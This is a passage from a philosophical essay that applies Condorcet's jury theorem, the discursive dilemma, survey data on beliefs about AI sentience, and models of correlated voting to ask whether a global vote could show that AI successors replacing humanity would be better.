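A real electorate would probably contain both kinds of voter. *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994), by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, describes what can happen in that case. In his example, adapted to AI successors, 40% of voters would personally gain from the successors and 60% would lose. In both groups, 80% believe the successor future would be worse for the common good. The gainers all vote for their own interests, and the losers all vote for what they believe to be the common good.

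The gainers, who make up 40% of the electorate, all vote yes. So do the one in five losers who think AI successors would serve the common good, which adds 12%. The proposition passes with 52% of the vote, although it is against the interests of 60% of voters and 80% believe it is against the common good.

Nobody could work out from the total whether people voted for the common good or for their own interests. A yes vote of 52% could occur because everyone voted on the common good and 52% believed that AI successors would serve it, or because everyone voted selfishly and 52% stood to gain.

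Berndt Rasmussen replies that mistakes rather than mixed motives cause the trouble in this example. She defines the common good as the majority's interest, so the 20% who think that yes serves the common good are wrong. She gets the same 52% when all voters are purely selfish and a fifth of the losers misjudge their own interests. If nobody is mistaken, mixed motives are harmless, because people in the majority vote the same way whether they are selfish or public-spirited, and public-spirited people in the minority vote with them. Wolff may not have disagreed, since Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) quotes him as saying that his key assumption is that morally motivated people can be mistaken.

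But her defence depends on equating the common good with the majority's interest, which we cannot do for AI successors because most of those affected are not voters. Suppose that 60% of voters would gain from the successor future, that it would be worse from an impartial standpoint, and that everyone knows both facts. All of the 40% who would lose vote no. If nine in ten of the gainers vote selfishly and the rest vote impartially, yes wins with 54%. If only eight in ten vote selfishly, yes loses with 48%. The result changes even though no voter is mistaken and the successors are the same.

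The obvious remedy is to ask voters separately whether the successor future would be good for them and whether it would be better overall. Some people would still give the same selfish answer to both questions, but anyone who had merely misread the original question could express both opinions.

### Voting on the parts

The proposition about AI successors also combines several claims that people might want to judge separately. Suppose everyone agrees that it is true only if all of these are true, and false otherwise:

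1. The successors would be conscious.
2. If they were conscious, their lives would go well.
3. If they were conscious and their lives went well, that good would more than make up for humanity's end.

Not everyone would accept this list. Someone who values knowledge or art for its own sake might want successors even if they felt nothing. But the list is close to what many people seem to have in mind, including those who think we should step aside only for conscious machines.

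Voters could fall into three equal groups. One doubts that machines could be conscious but accepts the other two claims. Another thinks the machines would be conscious but miserable, perhaps because they would copy themselves until resources ran out. The last expects happy, conscious machines but thinks they could never make up for the loss of humanity.

| | Conscious? | Lives go well? | Makes up for humanity's end? | Successor future better? |
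|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Group C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each part wins two thirds of the vote, and if all three parts are true then so is the proposition, yet every voter rejects it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each voter in the table is consistent, but the majority's four answers cannot all be true. More parts would widen the gap. With ten equal groups and ten parts, each part could win 90% of the vote while nobody accepted the proposition.

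Two procedures give a consistent result. In a premise-based procedure, people vote on the parts and the conclusion follows logically from the results, which for the votes in the table is a yes. In a conclusion-based procedure, people vote only on the conclusion, and the result is a unanimous no. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that the more reliable procedure depends roughly on whether voters are better at judging the parts or the conclusion.

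Suppose that all three parts are true and that each voter has a 70% chance of judging each part correctly, independently of the other parts and the other voters. If a large electorate voted on each part separately, it would almost certainly accept all three. But a voter accepts the whole proposition only if she accepts every part, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. So a direct vote on the proposition would almost certainly reject it, even though it is true. For a large electorate to be likely to accept it in a direct vote, each voter would need a chance of more than about 79% of judging each part correctly.

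Direct voting does better if voters judge one of the parts badly. Suppose the third part is false but each voter has only a 40% chance of seeing this, while the first two parts are true and voters judge them as well as before. In a vote on the parts, the majority would accept all three and so approve AI successors by mistake. In a direct vote, only about 29% would say yes, so the majority would correctly reject them. The next section covers how well people would really judge each part.

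Voting on the parts at least shows people's reasons. In the table, everyone would vote no in a direct vote, yet two thirds of voters reject each of the reasons for a no, and the direct result would not show this disagreement. But it would be odd to tell an electorate that it had approved its own replacement when every member thought this a bad idea.

### What kind of claim each part is

The first part is both empirical, since it depends on how the successors would work, and conceptual, since two people could agree on everything that happens inside a machine and still disagree about whether it is conscious. The second part combines empirical claims about what the successors' lives would contain with an evaluative claim about what makes a life go well. If the successors spent their time solving mathematical problems and felt mild contentment, some people would call that a good life and others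 an empty one.

The third part is mainly evaluative but partly empirical, because how much would make up for humanity's end depends on how good the human future would otherwise have been. Expressivists could therefore accept the jury theorem for some of the ballot. They could treat a majority's view as evidence about how the successors would behave, or how long humanity would have lasted, but not about the third part.

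Voters' answers would be harder to check afterwards than guesses about an ox's weight. Observers could follow how the successors lived, including whether they cooperated or fought and whether they achieved their aims, but they could not observe consciousness as directly. The successors might say they were conscious, but machines that had learned from human writing might say so even if they were not. Nobody could observe the human future that the successors had replaced, so that side of the comparison would always be a guess.

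Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss cases in which the available evidence does not settle the truth, as when a court has to decide on inconclusive evidence. They note Landemore's point that sometimes the truth never comes out with certainty. This is no objection to step 1, because a proposition can be true even if nobody can ever confirm it. But it limits what a vote can achieve. Voters can only respond to the evidence they have, and if that evidence fits both answers, adding more voters will not reveal which one is correct.

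Voters may be better placed to judge the evaluative claim in the third part than the claim about consciousness. Dietrich and Spiekermann make an exception for mathematics, where logic settles whether a conjecture is true. Mathematicians can still get it wrong, but not because evidence is missing. Some moral realists think that careful reflection can reach basic truths about value in a similar way. If they are right, we already have everything we need to work out whether happy machines could make up for the end of humanity. But whether the machines would be happy, or feel anything at all, depends partly on systems that nobody has built yet.

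## Are voters better than chance on this question?

Even if there is a fact about whether a future with AI successors would be better, voters may be bad at finding it. Step 2 of the argument is that they are more likely than not to judge the proposition correctly, meaning their competence, p, is above 1/2. A good record on taxes or schools is not enough, because they need this competence on the question of AI successors.

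Voters also need to be more likely right than wrong whichever answer is correct. In an electorate where everyone votes no without thinking, each voter has a competence of 1 if the successor future would be worse and 0 if it would be better. The majority votes no in either case, so nobody learns anything from the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same condition for judges in a court, who must each be more likely right than wrong both if the defendant is guilty and if the defendant is innocent.

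### Competent at what?

Whether someone is competent depends on the reference class, Dietrich and Spiekermann's term for the set of questions over which we average her successes and failures. A juror may be right in most criminal trials but will usually be wrong in those where an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security camera. In those trials, she may be right only when she isn't paying attention to the evidence.

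The proposition about AI successors belongs to many classes of question, including political questions, moral questions, questions about which things have minds, and questions about whether one's own group should make way for another. People could be good at answering some of these and terrible at others.

Suppose a voter answers 100 ballot questions in her life. On 90 of them she has a 64% chance of being right, and on the other 10 she has a 30% chance, so her average is about 61%. In a very large electorate of independent voters with the same chances, the majority would almost certainly be right on each of the 90 questions and wrong on each of the 10. We can't tell from the average which group the question about AI successors is in.

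*The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) gives a reason to think that voters' competence varies by topic. If people vote for what they believe to be true, a large electorate that splits 55 to 45 on one issue and 70 to 30 on another must be more competent on one than on the other, whether its majorities are right or wrong.

The narrowest class of questions contains only the one about AI successors, and nobody has a track record on that. We can still ask whether people's reasons for voting each way would have much to do with the truth.

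### Why we can't just assume competence

In *Epistocracy of the Educated* and the chapter that follows it in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund rejects the assumption that voters are slightly better than chance. The assumption may seem modest, since someone who knew nothing could toss a coin and be right half the time. But a person who thinks can do worse than a coin toss, because people who think systematically often make systematic errors.

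Estlund's example is the US Congress, where Democrats and Republicans vote against each other on many issues. If they always disagreed and one party was right 60% of the time, the other would be right 40% of the time. Either party could easily be worse than chance, and Estlund doesn't think it absurd that the same kinds of error could make the average member of Congress worse than chance too. The same reasoning applies to AI successors, since thoughtful people vote on both sides and one side is wrong.

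His other argument, the disjunction problem, is that voters can do worse than chance when one answer covers many possibilities. In an old story, several blind men each touch a different part of an elephant. If we ask them whether the animal is an elephant, "no" covers hippos, rhinos, mules and horses, so a man who has felt a single leg has good reason to say no. He will be wrong, while a coin flip would be right half the time. A no vote on AI successors also covers many possibilities. The successors might feel nothing, suffer, fight one another, or lead happy lives that are still worth less than ours.

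Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that Estlund overstates the problem, which arises only when one option is much more specific than the other. Even then, they argue, voters can be right most of the time overall, because the specific option will rarely be correct. The blind men, for example, would have an excellent record if hardly any of the animals they met were elephants. This is a fair reply to a general attack on voting, but we want to know how often voters are right when the more specific option is correct.

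Another argument is that nobody should stay worse than chance for long, because a voter who realises she is usually wrong can reverse all her judgments and become usually right. A weather forecaster could do this within a few weeks. But the method depends on finding out the right answers, and nobody will be able to check a long series of votes about replacing civilisations.

Estlund has shown that we can't simply assume voters are better than chance. They may still be, so we have to look at the reasons for and against trusting them.

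### Why people might judge well

Someone defending a world vote needs to show only that voters are, on average, slightly better than chance. As Dietrich and Spiekermann note, nobody needs to know the exact value of p, the probability that a voter is right, only that it is above 1/2.

Voters might do better than chance because they know something about what makes a life go well. Everyone knows from experience what it is like to be bored, loved, lonely or in pain, and a nurse or a bus driver has as much of this experience as an engineer. This knowledge is less useful if the successors are very unlike us. A being that never tires and can copy itself may not need friends or rest, and voters could easily assume that what is good for people is good for any being.

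Ordinary moral sense may also protect people from bad arguments. Faggella seems to infer greater moral value from greater ability, but most people don't think a brilliant adult counts for more than a baby. The American public also tends to agree that sentient AIs would deserve some moral consideration, though less than humans, according to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024). A successionist may see the lower ranking as prejudice, but people who cared only about their own species would have no reason to give machines any consideration.

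A large electorate is also hard for a small faction to sway. People who work together on AI and discuss it often can talk one another into an idea that would seem bizarre to outsiders. In a worldwide vote, they would be far outnumbered by people who had never felt its appeal. This is an advantage when the faction is wrong, but small factions are sometimes right before everyone else, as the early abolitionists were, and they would also struggle to win such a vote.

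Finally, we might assume that voters, like people in general, are usually right about what they tell us. Goodin and Estlund discuss this "principle of charity" and explain that it makes large majorities more persuasive than small ones. If 70% of voters agree, their competence is either 0.7 or 0.3, and a charitable person finds 0.3 hard to believe. If 50.1% agree, the choice is between 0.501 and 0.499, and even a charitable person could believe either. They leave open whether we should be charitable in a particular case.

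### Why people might judge badly

Voters have had no practice or feedback on this kind of question, unlike the people who guessed the weight of Galton's ox. They would have to rely on analogies, such as children succeeding their parents or settlers displacing an existing population. These analogies support opposite answers, and no past cases show which is the better guide.

The science of consciousness can't help voters much yet. *Personality testing of large language models* reports that researchers have no consensus on what a being needs to be conscious, so even a voter who has read everything on the subject may have to guess whether the successors would feel anything.

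People may also favour their own kind. Goodin and Estlund describe a vote on a racially charged issue in which 90% of voters take one side, and 90% of the electorate is white. They would want a lot of reassurance, for instance from a breakdown by district, that people were voting on the merits and not on racial lines. A vote on AI successors raises the same suspicion even more strongly, because every voter belongs to the species that would be replaced. If 90% voted no, we would have no non-human voters to compare them with to check for bias.

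But a preference for humanity isn't necessarily a mistake. Some people think the survival of our species and its traditions adds value that no substitute could replace. If they are right, voters who are attached to humanity are responding to that value. So we can't decide whether the attachment is a bias without first deciding part of what the vote is meant to settle.

But people also readily see minds in machines that talk fluently, which would help the successors. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a survey in which most American participants attributed at least some phenomenal consciousness (felt experience) to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *The Embodied Hijack* describes research in which people kept seeing minds in systems even after researchers told them plainly that the systems were artificial. It also cites a review which found that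 users consistently ascribe beliefs and intentions to machines that, by their own account, have none.

The features that make people think a chatbot is conscious may have little to do with whether it is. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot's apparent knowledge affected respondents' judgments less than whether it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion. A company could train a chatbot to say "I might be wrong" more often, and many people would find it more conscious, whether or not it felt anything. But the same cue made some respondents less inclined to see consciousness, so some of the errors may cancel out in a large vote.

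These results don't prove that people are wrong about chatbots. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* calls the pattern "over-attribution", which assumes that present systems are not conscious. If they are, the participants who attributed consciousness to them were right. But people would probably respond to fluent, emotional language in much the same way whether or not a system was conscious. They might also overlook a conscious machine that never spoke.

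We can't expect the preference for humans and the tendency to see minds in machines to cancel out, because they affect different parts of the question. A voter may be too ready to believe that the successors would be conscious, yet too reluctant to believe that they could make up for the loss of humanity. She would then vote no, just as she would have without the first error.

### What surveys can tell us

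The Sentience Institute, a non-profit think tank, surveys American adults about AI in a series called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). The first wave, in late 2021, had a nationally representative sample of 1,232 people. The institute puts the margin of error in the 2021 and 2023 waves at about three percentage points.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report the survey wave from November and December 2024. They asked the same questions of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults and of 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website that researchers use to recruit participants. The questions included whether sentient robots or AIs already exist and whether they are possible.

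| | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs exist (representative sample) | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Sentient AIs exist (Prolific) | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| Sentient AIs are possible (representative sample) | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Sentient AIs are possible (Prolific) | 41% | 25% | 34% |

If everyone in the representative sample who was unsure had tossed a coin, 64% would have said that no sentient AI exists yet. Their competence on that question would be 0.64 if that answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, and, as in any vote, the count alone can't establish which.

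The surveys also don't show that experience with AI makes people better judges. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample, yet fewer of them believed that sentient AIs already exist. In the survey cited by *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, people who knew AI systems better attributed more consciousness to them. The results may differ because attributing some consciousness to a chatbot is a weaker claim than calling it sentient, or because the two groups of participants differed in other ways. Either way, we can't assume that familiarity with AI always shifts people's views in the same direction, or that it makes those views more accurate.

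The AIMS question closest to the ballot was about banning the development of sentient AI, which 66% supported in the representative sample and 57% on Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues report 58% for 2021 and 62% for 2023 and advise caution about trends. They calculate these percentages only from people who expressed an opinion.

A person could support the ban because she fears sentient machines, worries that companies would mistreat them, or thinks nobody has the right to create them. She might still believe that a civilisation of such machines would be splendid. The 66% support for the ban suggests that a vote on AI successors would fail, but it isn't the result of such a vote, and it can't show that those who voted against them would be right.

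The nine-point gap between the samples is a reason not to read too much into any single poll. The samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the items, and age, income and politics did not fully explain the gap. For moral concern about AI, factors outside the researchers' model accounted for 95.7% of the difference. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* adds that an earlier Sentience Institute survey, on factory farming, failed to replicate.

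Opinions on these matters also seem easy to change. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* describes an experiment in which a message mentioning corporations and, in some countries, nature changed the minds of 16.6% of the people who had opposed legal personhood for AIs. If a similar message had the same effect on an electorate that was 60% against AI successors, and nobody moved the other way, the vote would be almost exactly even. Persuadable voters may still be competent, since a good reason should change people's minds. But then p depends on what they hear before they vote, and we can't predict it from a survey of their present opinions.

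Attitudes have also changed outside experiments. Americans perceived significantly more mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021 and became significantly more concerned about its welfare (Pauketat 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). They may have been learning from better systems or just responding to more fluent ones.

Survey forecasts about AI could eventually test the public's judgment. Pauketat and colleagues report that the American public expects general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. If researchers can agree on what counts as an arrival, they can check these forecasts. Accurate forecasts would show that the public understands the pace of technology, but that is only a small part of what voters would need to know about AI successors.

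### Truths that are easy to reject

Some truths are hard to recognise because many things have to be true at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "incredible truths" and gives the example of a panel asked whether the world will warm by 2.3 degrees. Even if the figure is exactly right, the evidence may fit 2.2 or 2.4 degrees almost as well, so a sensible expert would probably say no.

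The proposition about AI successors is similarly demanding if, as before, it requires that the successors would be conscious, that their lives would go well, and that this would more than make up for humanity's end. Suppose a voter has a 0.6 probability of judging each claim correctly, independently of the others, and votes yes only if she accepts all three.

| What is true | Chance that she votes yes | Chance that she votes correctly |
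|---|---|---|
| All three claims | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Two of the claims | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| One of the claims | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| None of the claims | 6.4% | 93.6% |

Like the 70% voters earlier, she is better than chance on every part but still usually rejects the proposition when it is true. With 101 independent voters like her, the chance of a yes majority is far below one in a million. A large majority would vote no in every row of the table, so we couldn't infer from its verdict which row we were in.

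A voter can have good reason to reject a true proposition that requires three claims to all be true. If she thinks each claim is 75% likely and independent of the others, she should think all three together are only about 42% likely.

Her overall record could still be impressive. Suppose each claim is as likely to be true as false, so the whole proposition has a one in eight chance of being true. On average, she votes correctly about 80% of the time. This is the kind of competence Dietrich and Spiekermann have in mind when they say that voters can survive Estlund's objection. But somebody who always voted no without reading the ballot would be right 87.5% of the time. A large majority of careful voters would also be right 87.5% of the time, because it too would always vote no.

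We might learn more from the size of the no vote. With 10,001 voters, luck typically moves the yes share by less than half a percentage point, so we could easily distinguish a yes share of 21.6% from one of 14.4%. But to interpret the share, we would have to know in advance how good voters were at judging each claim. If their competence on each claim was about 0.524, a true proposition would get 14.4% of the vote, the same as a proposition with one false part gets when competence is 0.6.

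Real voters might not check three claims one by one. They might instead picture the successors' world and form a single impression of how good it is. That impression could be more accurate than the calculation suggests, or less accurate if it came mostly from films about robots.

### How the wording and the default change the result

The successor future lost in that example because its supporters had to prove everything. A ballot could put the same burden on humanity by stating that the human future would be better and explaining that this requires humanity to survive for a very long time, human lives to go well, and those lives to contain more of value than the successors' lives. A voter who judged each of these correctly with probability 0.6 would accept the proposition only 21.6% of the time, even if it were true. The same electorate could therefore reject both the claim that AI successors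 would be better and the claim that humans would be.

The AIMS answers show how much the result of a vote can depend on what uncertain people do. If the representative sample had voted on the statement "sentient AI is possible", and everyone who was unsure had voted no, the statement would have lost by 65% to 35%. If the same people, with the same opinions, had voted on "sentient AI is impossible", and the unsure had again voted no, that statement would have lost by 75% to 25%.

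Four in ten people were unsure about a question much simpler than the worth of a whole civilisation. If a ballot treats the continuation of humanity as the default, caution will lead many of the unsure to vote for it. That may be sensible when the alternative is irreversible, but it is a mistake to count a no vote cast out of uncertainty as evidence that the successor future would be worse. An "undecided" box would help, though the jury theorem in its usual form doesn't allow for undecided votes.

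The wording of the ballot question matters too. In the 2016 referendum, British voters decided whether the United Kingdom "should" remain in the European Union. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that a question using "prefer" would have invited people to report their preferences, while "better" and "better for the UK" would have raised two different questions of fact. Likewise, a voter who thinks that the successor future would be better, but that it would be wrong to bring it about, would vote yes on whether it is "better" and no on whether it "should" happen. If we took her "no" as her view of which future is better, we would count a correct judgment as an error.

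### Would experts do better?

If ordinary voters may be worse than chance, we could consult only people who study AI and consciousness. That would help only if they were better at finding the answer. Even if they were, whether their knowledge entitled them to decide would be a separate question.

*Personality testing of large language models* cites authors who argue that AI could become conscious and self-aware, and others who hold that consciousness is a uniquely human or biological trait that no machine could replicate. More data about a particular system can't easily settle this disagreement, because people who think consciousness requires a living body will deny that any machine is conscious, however it behaves.

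Researchers also interpret the same behaviour differently. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out an argument for attributing mental states to chatbots. We can predict what an assistant will say by treating it as a helpful being with beliefs and goals, and one explanation is that it really has something like them. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* draws on how language models work to argue that calling any of them conscious is part of a wider habit of describing machines as if they were people. Both could be partly right, since a system might have beliefs and goals in some useful sense without feeling anything, but the value of a successor's life may depend on whether it feels.

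Technical knowledge doesn't prevent the errors that ordinary people make. In 2022 a Google engineer talked with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, and concluded that it was sentient. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. The engineer knew far more about such systems than most voters do, but was still moved by how LaMDA talked about emotions and self-awareness.

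When experts split evenly, half of them are right, whatever the truth is. Their average competence on that question is then 0.5, and a panel of a thousand is no better than a coin flip. If they split 70 to 30, their average competence is either 0.7 or 0.3, and we again face Goodin and Estlund's choice between the two. We may be more inclined to trust experts than the public, but then their majority is persuasive because we trust them, and we need evidence for that trust other than the vote.

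Estlund gives a further reason for caution, which he calls the demographic objection. Education may improve people's judgment, but the educated may also share some other feature that makes it worse. For instance, if people who sought education were more racist than everyone else, the harm from their racism could outweigh the benefit of their learning. We could correct the group for race, class and gender and still not know what other biases came with the education, including some nobody thought to test for.

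People who choose careers in AI may find the idea of intelligent machines more appealing than other people do, and some own shares in the companies that build them. Suppose all three claims in the proposition are true, and an expert's knowledge raises her competence on whether the successors would be conscious from 0.6 to 0.75. If she worried about seeming biased and overcorrected in humanity's favour, her competence on whether the successors could make up for humanity's end might fall to 0.45. She would then vote correctly about 20% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary voter. If enthusiasm biased her towards the successors instead, she would vote correctly more often in this case, but she would also be more likely to approve successors who could not make up for what was lost.

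No single field covers the whole question. A neuroscientist may know which theories of consciousness fit the evidence from brains, and an engineer may know how a machine produces its answers, but neither has studied whether a happy civilisation of machines could make up for the end of ours. Moral philosophers have, but they disagree about what makes a life good, as other people do.

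## How much a vote proves when judgments are correlated

Even if voters are slightly better than chance at judging AI successors, a large majority is strong evidence only if their errors are independent enough to cancel out, which is step 3 of the argument. A correlation too weak to notice can keep a majority from being more than, say, 70% reliable, however many people vote.

### Why a secret ballot is not enough

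Two votes are causally independent if neither affects the other. A secret ballot comes close to guaranteeing this, since voters can't copy votes they can't see. But Condorcet's theorem needs probabilistic independence, which means that learning one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is.

Two voters who have never heard of each other may have watched the same documentary about machine minds. Both are more likely to vote correctly if the documentary was accurate, and incorrectly if it was wrong. So if we learn that one of them made a mistake, we should suspect the documentary and expect the other to have made the same mistake.

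The documentary is a common cause of their votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several others, including shared language, concepts and methods. Some common causes are unrelated to the question, such as a hot or noisy room that makes a whole jury think less clearly. The resulting correlations are usually positive, so voters tend to be right or wrong together.

People's votes can be correlated because of which answer is correct. In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that one answer is often easier to recognise than the other. For example, the voters described earlier who had to accept three separate claims were right about 94% of the time if all three were false, but only about 22% of the time if all three were true. Learning that one such voter was right therefore gives us some reason to think that the claims are false, and so that most of the other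 voters were right too.

### Holding the common causes fixed

The usual way to deal with a common cause is to condition on it, which means considering only cases where it takes the same value. Suppose we already know that the documentary was accurate. If one viewer then votes incorrectly, perhaps because she was tired or distracted, we learn nothing new about the documentary, and so nothing about the other viewers. If we condition on every common cause, and the votes don't affect one another directly, we can reasonably treat the votes as independent.

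But the theorem then needs a stronger kind of competence. Voters must be more likely right than wrong whatever values the common causes take, including when the evidence is misleading. The earlier case of the innocent defendant who looks like the murderer shows why this is almost impossible.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no way of understanding the probabilities makes both premises reasonable at once. The more we hold fixed, the more plausible independence becomes and the less plausible competence becomes:

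| What we hold fixed | Are votes independent? | Are voters better than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| Only which answer is correct | Implausible | Plausible |
| Which answer is correct and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

The two premises are logically consistent, since both would hold in a world where evidence never misled anyone. They might also nearly hold if every voter could collect her own fresh evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each separately test the same patient for a virus. Even then, something about the patient's body might spoil all the tests. Voters on AI successors are in a worse position, because nobody can test a civilisation that does not exist yet.

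Another option is to consider only this ballot and the evidence that voters actually have. Given that evidence, their votes may be independent, and their competence is either above or below 1/2. But we don't know which, because we don't know whether the evidence is misleading, and if we knew that, we would hardly need the vote.

### The accuracy ceiling

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, respond by weakening the competence premise. Their competence-sensitive theorem allows voters to be worse than chance on some problems. It requires only that competence be above 1/2 by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. For example, it must be 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and 0.9 at least as often as 0.1. Voters must also be equally competent on any given problem, and independent once we hold the problem's common causes fixed.

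Under these conditions, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches a ceiling equal to the probability that the common causes are helpful plus half the probability that they are neutral. For example, if the shared evidence is helpful 50% of the time, neutral 30% and misleading 20%, the ceiling is 65%.

Suppose the shared evidence about AI successors is helpful with probability 0.7 and misleading with probability 0.3. Each voter has a competence of 0.6 if the evidence is helpful and 0.4 if it is misleading, so average competence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The table compares these voters with independent voters who always have a competence of 0.54.

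| Voters | Majority correct, independent voters | Majority correct, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.560 | 0.559 |
| 101 | 0.790 | 0.692 |
| 1,001 | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| 10,001 | above 0.999 | 0.700 |

In a group of three, the shared evidence makes almost no difference. With 1,001 voters, the majority is practically certain to be right if the evidence is helpful and wrong if it is misleading, so it is right 70% of the time. Adding voters cancels out individual mistakes in reading the evidence but doesn't improve the evidence itself.

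The correlation that causes this is tiny. The covariance of two votes equals the variance of the voters' competence, 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0084. Dividing by the variance of a single vote, 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484, gives a correlation of about 0.034. Learning that one voter was right raises the chance that another was right only from 54% to about 55.6%, which is too small a change to notice by comparing two such voters.

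Electorates with the same average competence and correlation can have different ceilings. Suppose the evidence is helpful only 30% of the time, when it gives voters a competence of 0.68, and slightly misleading the other 70% of the time, when it gives them 0.48. Average competence is still 0.54 and the correlation is still 0.034, but the majority in a very large electorate is right only 30% of the time, so it would be better to let one random voter decide. These voters fail Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition because their competence is often 0.48 and never 0.52.

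Serguei Kaniovski showed that groups with the same competence and the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often their majority is right, as Braha and de Aguiar (2026) note in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*. So even if we knew exactly how much each pair of voters agrees, we would not know how far to trust the majority.

The 0.7 ceiling is an assumption, as is any other ceiling we might assign to a vote on AI successors. To estimate the ceiling, we would need to know how often shared evidence misleads people on questions of this kind, and there are no past cases to count. Someone who thinks evidence about new kinds of minds usually misleads people should set the ceiling below one half.

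### Opinion leaders and social networks

In another model of dependence, some voters copy an opinion leader, such as a politician, a broadcaster or an advertising campaign. Each voter follows the leader with probability π and otherwise uses her own judgment. Braha and de Aguiar trace this model to 1989 work by Philip Boland and colleagues, which showed that one influential source can limit a group's accuracy however large the group is.

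Suppose the voters and the leader each have a 60% chance of being right. If each voter copies the leader 10% of the time, about 64% of them vote correctly when the leader is right and 54% when the leader is wrong, so the majority is right in both cases. If each voter copies the leader 30% of the time, the figures are 72% and 42%, so the majority always sides with the leader and is right only 60% of the time.

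In a large electorate, the leader decides the result once the probability π that a voter copies the leader is greater than 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each voter's competence. This threshold is about 17% when competence is 0.6, but only about 2% when it is 0.51. If voters in a worldwide electorate had a competence of 0.51 and copied an equally competent commentator just 3% of the time, their majority would be right 51% of the time instead of almost certainly right.

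*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) derives the correlation between votes from the leader's influence. When the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π², because both voters copy the leader with that probability. The 2% threshold then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0004. If voters differ in competence, the correlation can vary from pair to pair, but the covariance between two votes still depends only on the leader's influence and competence.

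According to Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Estlund showed in 1994 that copying opinion leaders can make a majority more reliable. In a huge electorate of independent voters who are each right 49% of the time, the majority is almost always wrong. If each voter has a 5% chance of copying a leader who is right 90% of the time, the majority is also right 90% of the time, which is no better than asking the leader alone.

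Instead of modelling one particular influence, we can ask how strongly voters are correlated on average. The variance of the share of correct votes is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{share}) = \frac{\bar v}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar c$$

where v̄ is the average variance of a single vote and c̄ is the average covariance between two voters. The term with v̄ shrinks as the number of voters, n, grows, but the term with c̄ does not. In the example with a ceiling of 0.7, the share of correct votes typically varies by about nine percentage points from its average, even with billions of voters. It is as unsteady as the vote share of about 30 independent people.

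Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that very large majorities are still almost certainly right if the average correlation is small enough. Pivato extends this to many other voting rules, provided the average correlation between voters' errors shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

Purely local influence can meet this condition. Suppose four billion voters live in groups of 1,000, and everyone in a group votes the same way. The vote then contains four million independent judgments, and a competence of 0.51 would be enough to make the majority almost certainly right. Pivato shows that networks containing a few extremely well-connected people can also meet the condition, as long as the average number of connections grows more slowly than the population. A film that everyone watches does not meet it, because the film links every pair of voters, however many there are.

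The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If shared evidence gave each voter a 0.6 chance of being right on some questions and a 0.8 chance on others, their errors would always be correlated, but the majority of a large electorate would almost always be right. Correlation limits a large electorate's accuracy only when the shared causes sometimes lead most voters to the wrong answer.

Braha and de Aguiar model a long campaign in which voters begin with no information of their own and repeatedly consult one another and a few leaders who never change their minds. At each step, a voter either adopts the opinion she hears or, with some probability, adopts the opposite one. Suppose three of five leaders are right and voters always adopt the opinion they hear. By the end of the campaign, each voter has a 60% chance of being right, and the correlation between any two voters' opinions is 1/6.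 By the model's formulas, the majority in a very large electorate is right about 69% of the time. If the voters had listened only to the leaders, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

More leaders would help. With 30 leaders on the right side and 20 on the wrong side, each voter would still have a 60% chance of being right, but the majority would be right about 92% of the time. In this model, a large electorate's accuracy depends on how many independent sources its opinions come from.

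The results also depend on who talks to whom. In simulations, networks dominated by a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities, because these people became secondary opinion leaders. Majorities were more accurate in networks where people mostly talked to their neighbours. If voters did the opposite of what they heard, even rarely, the majority in a very large electorate was no more accurate than a coin toss, because the noise outweighed the influence of the few leaders.

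We can't use these simulations to predict how a real vote on AI successors would go. The model leaves out reasons and evidence, and it assumes a campaign so long that in an electorate of a million, each voter would reconsider roughly a million times. We also couldn't measure the dependence among voters from the result of a single vote, because the same causes would affect everyone.

### What a lead of 100 votes would prove

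How strongly should the result of a vote change our minds? If votes are independent and voters have the same competence p whichever answer is correct, a lead of m votes for yes changes the odds that yes is correct as follows:

$$\text{odds after the vote} = \text{odds before the vote} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}$$

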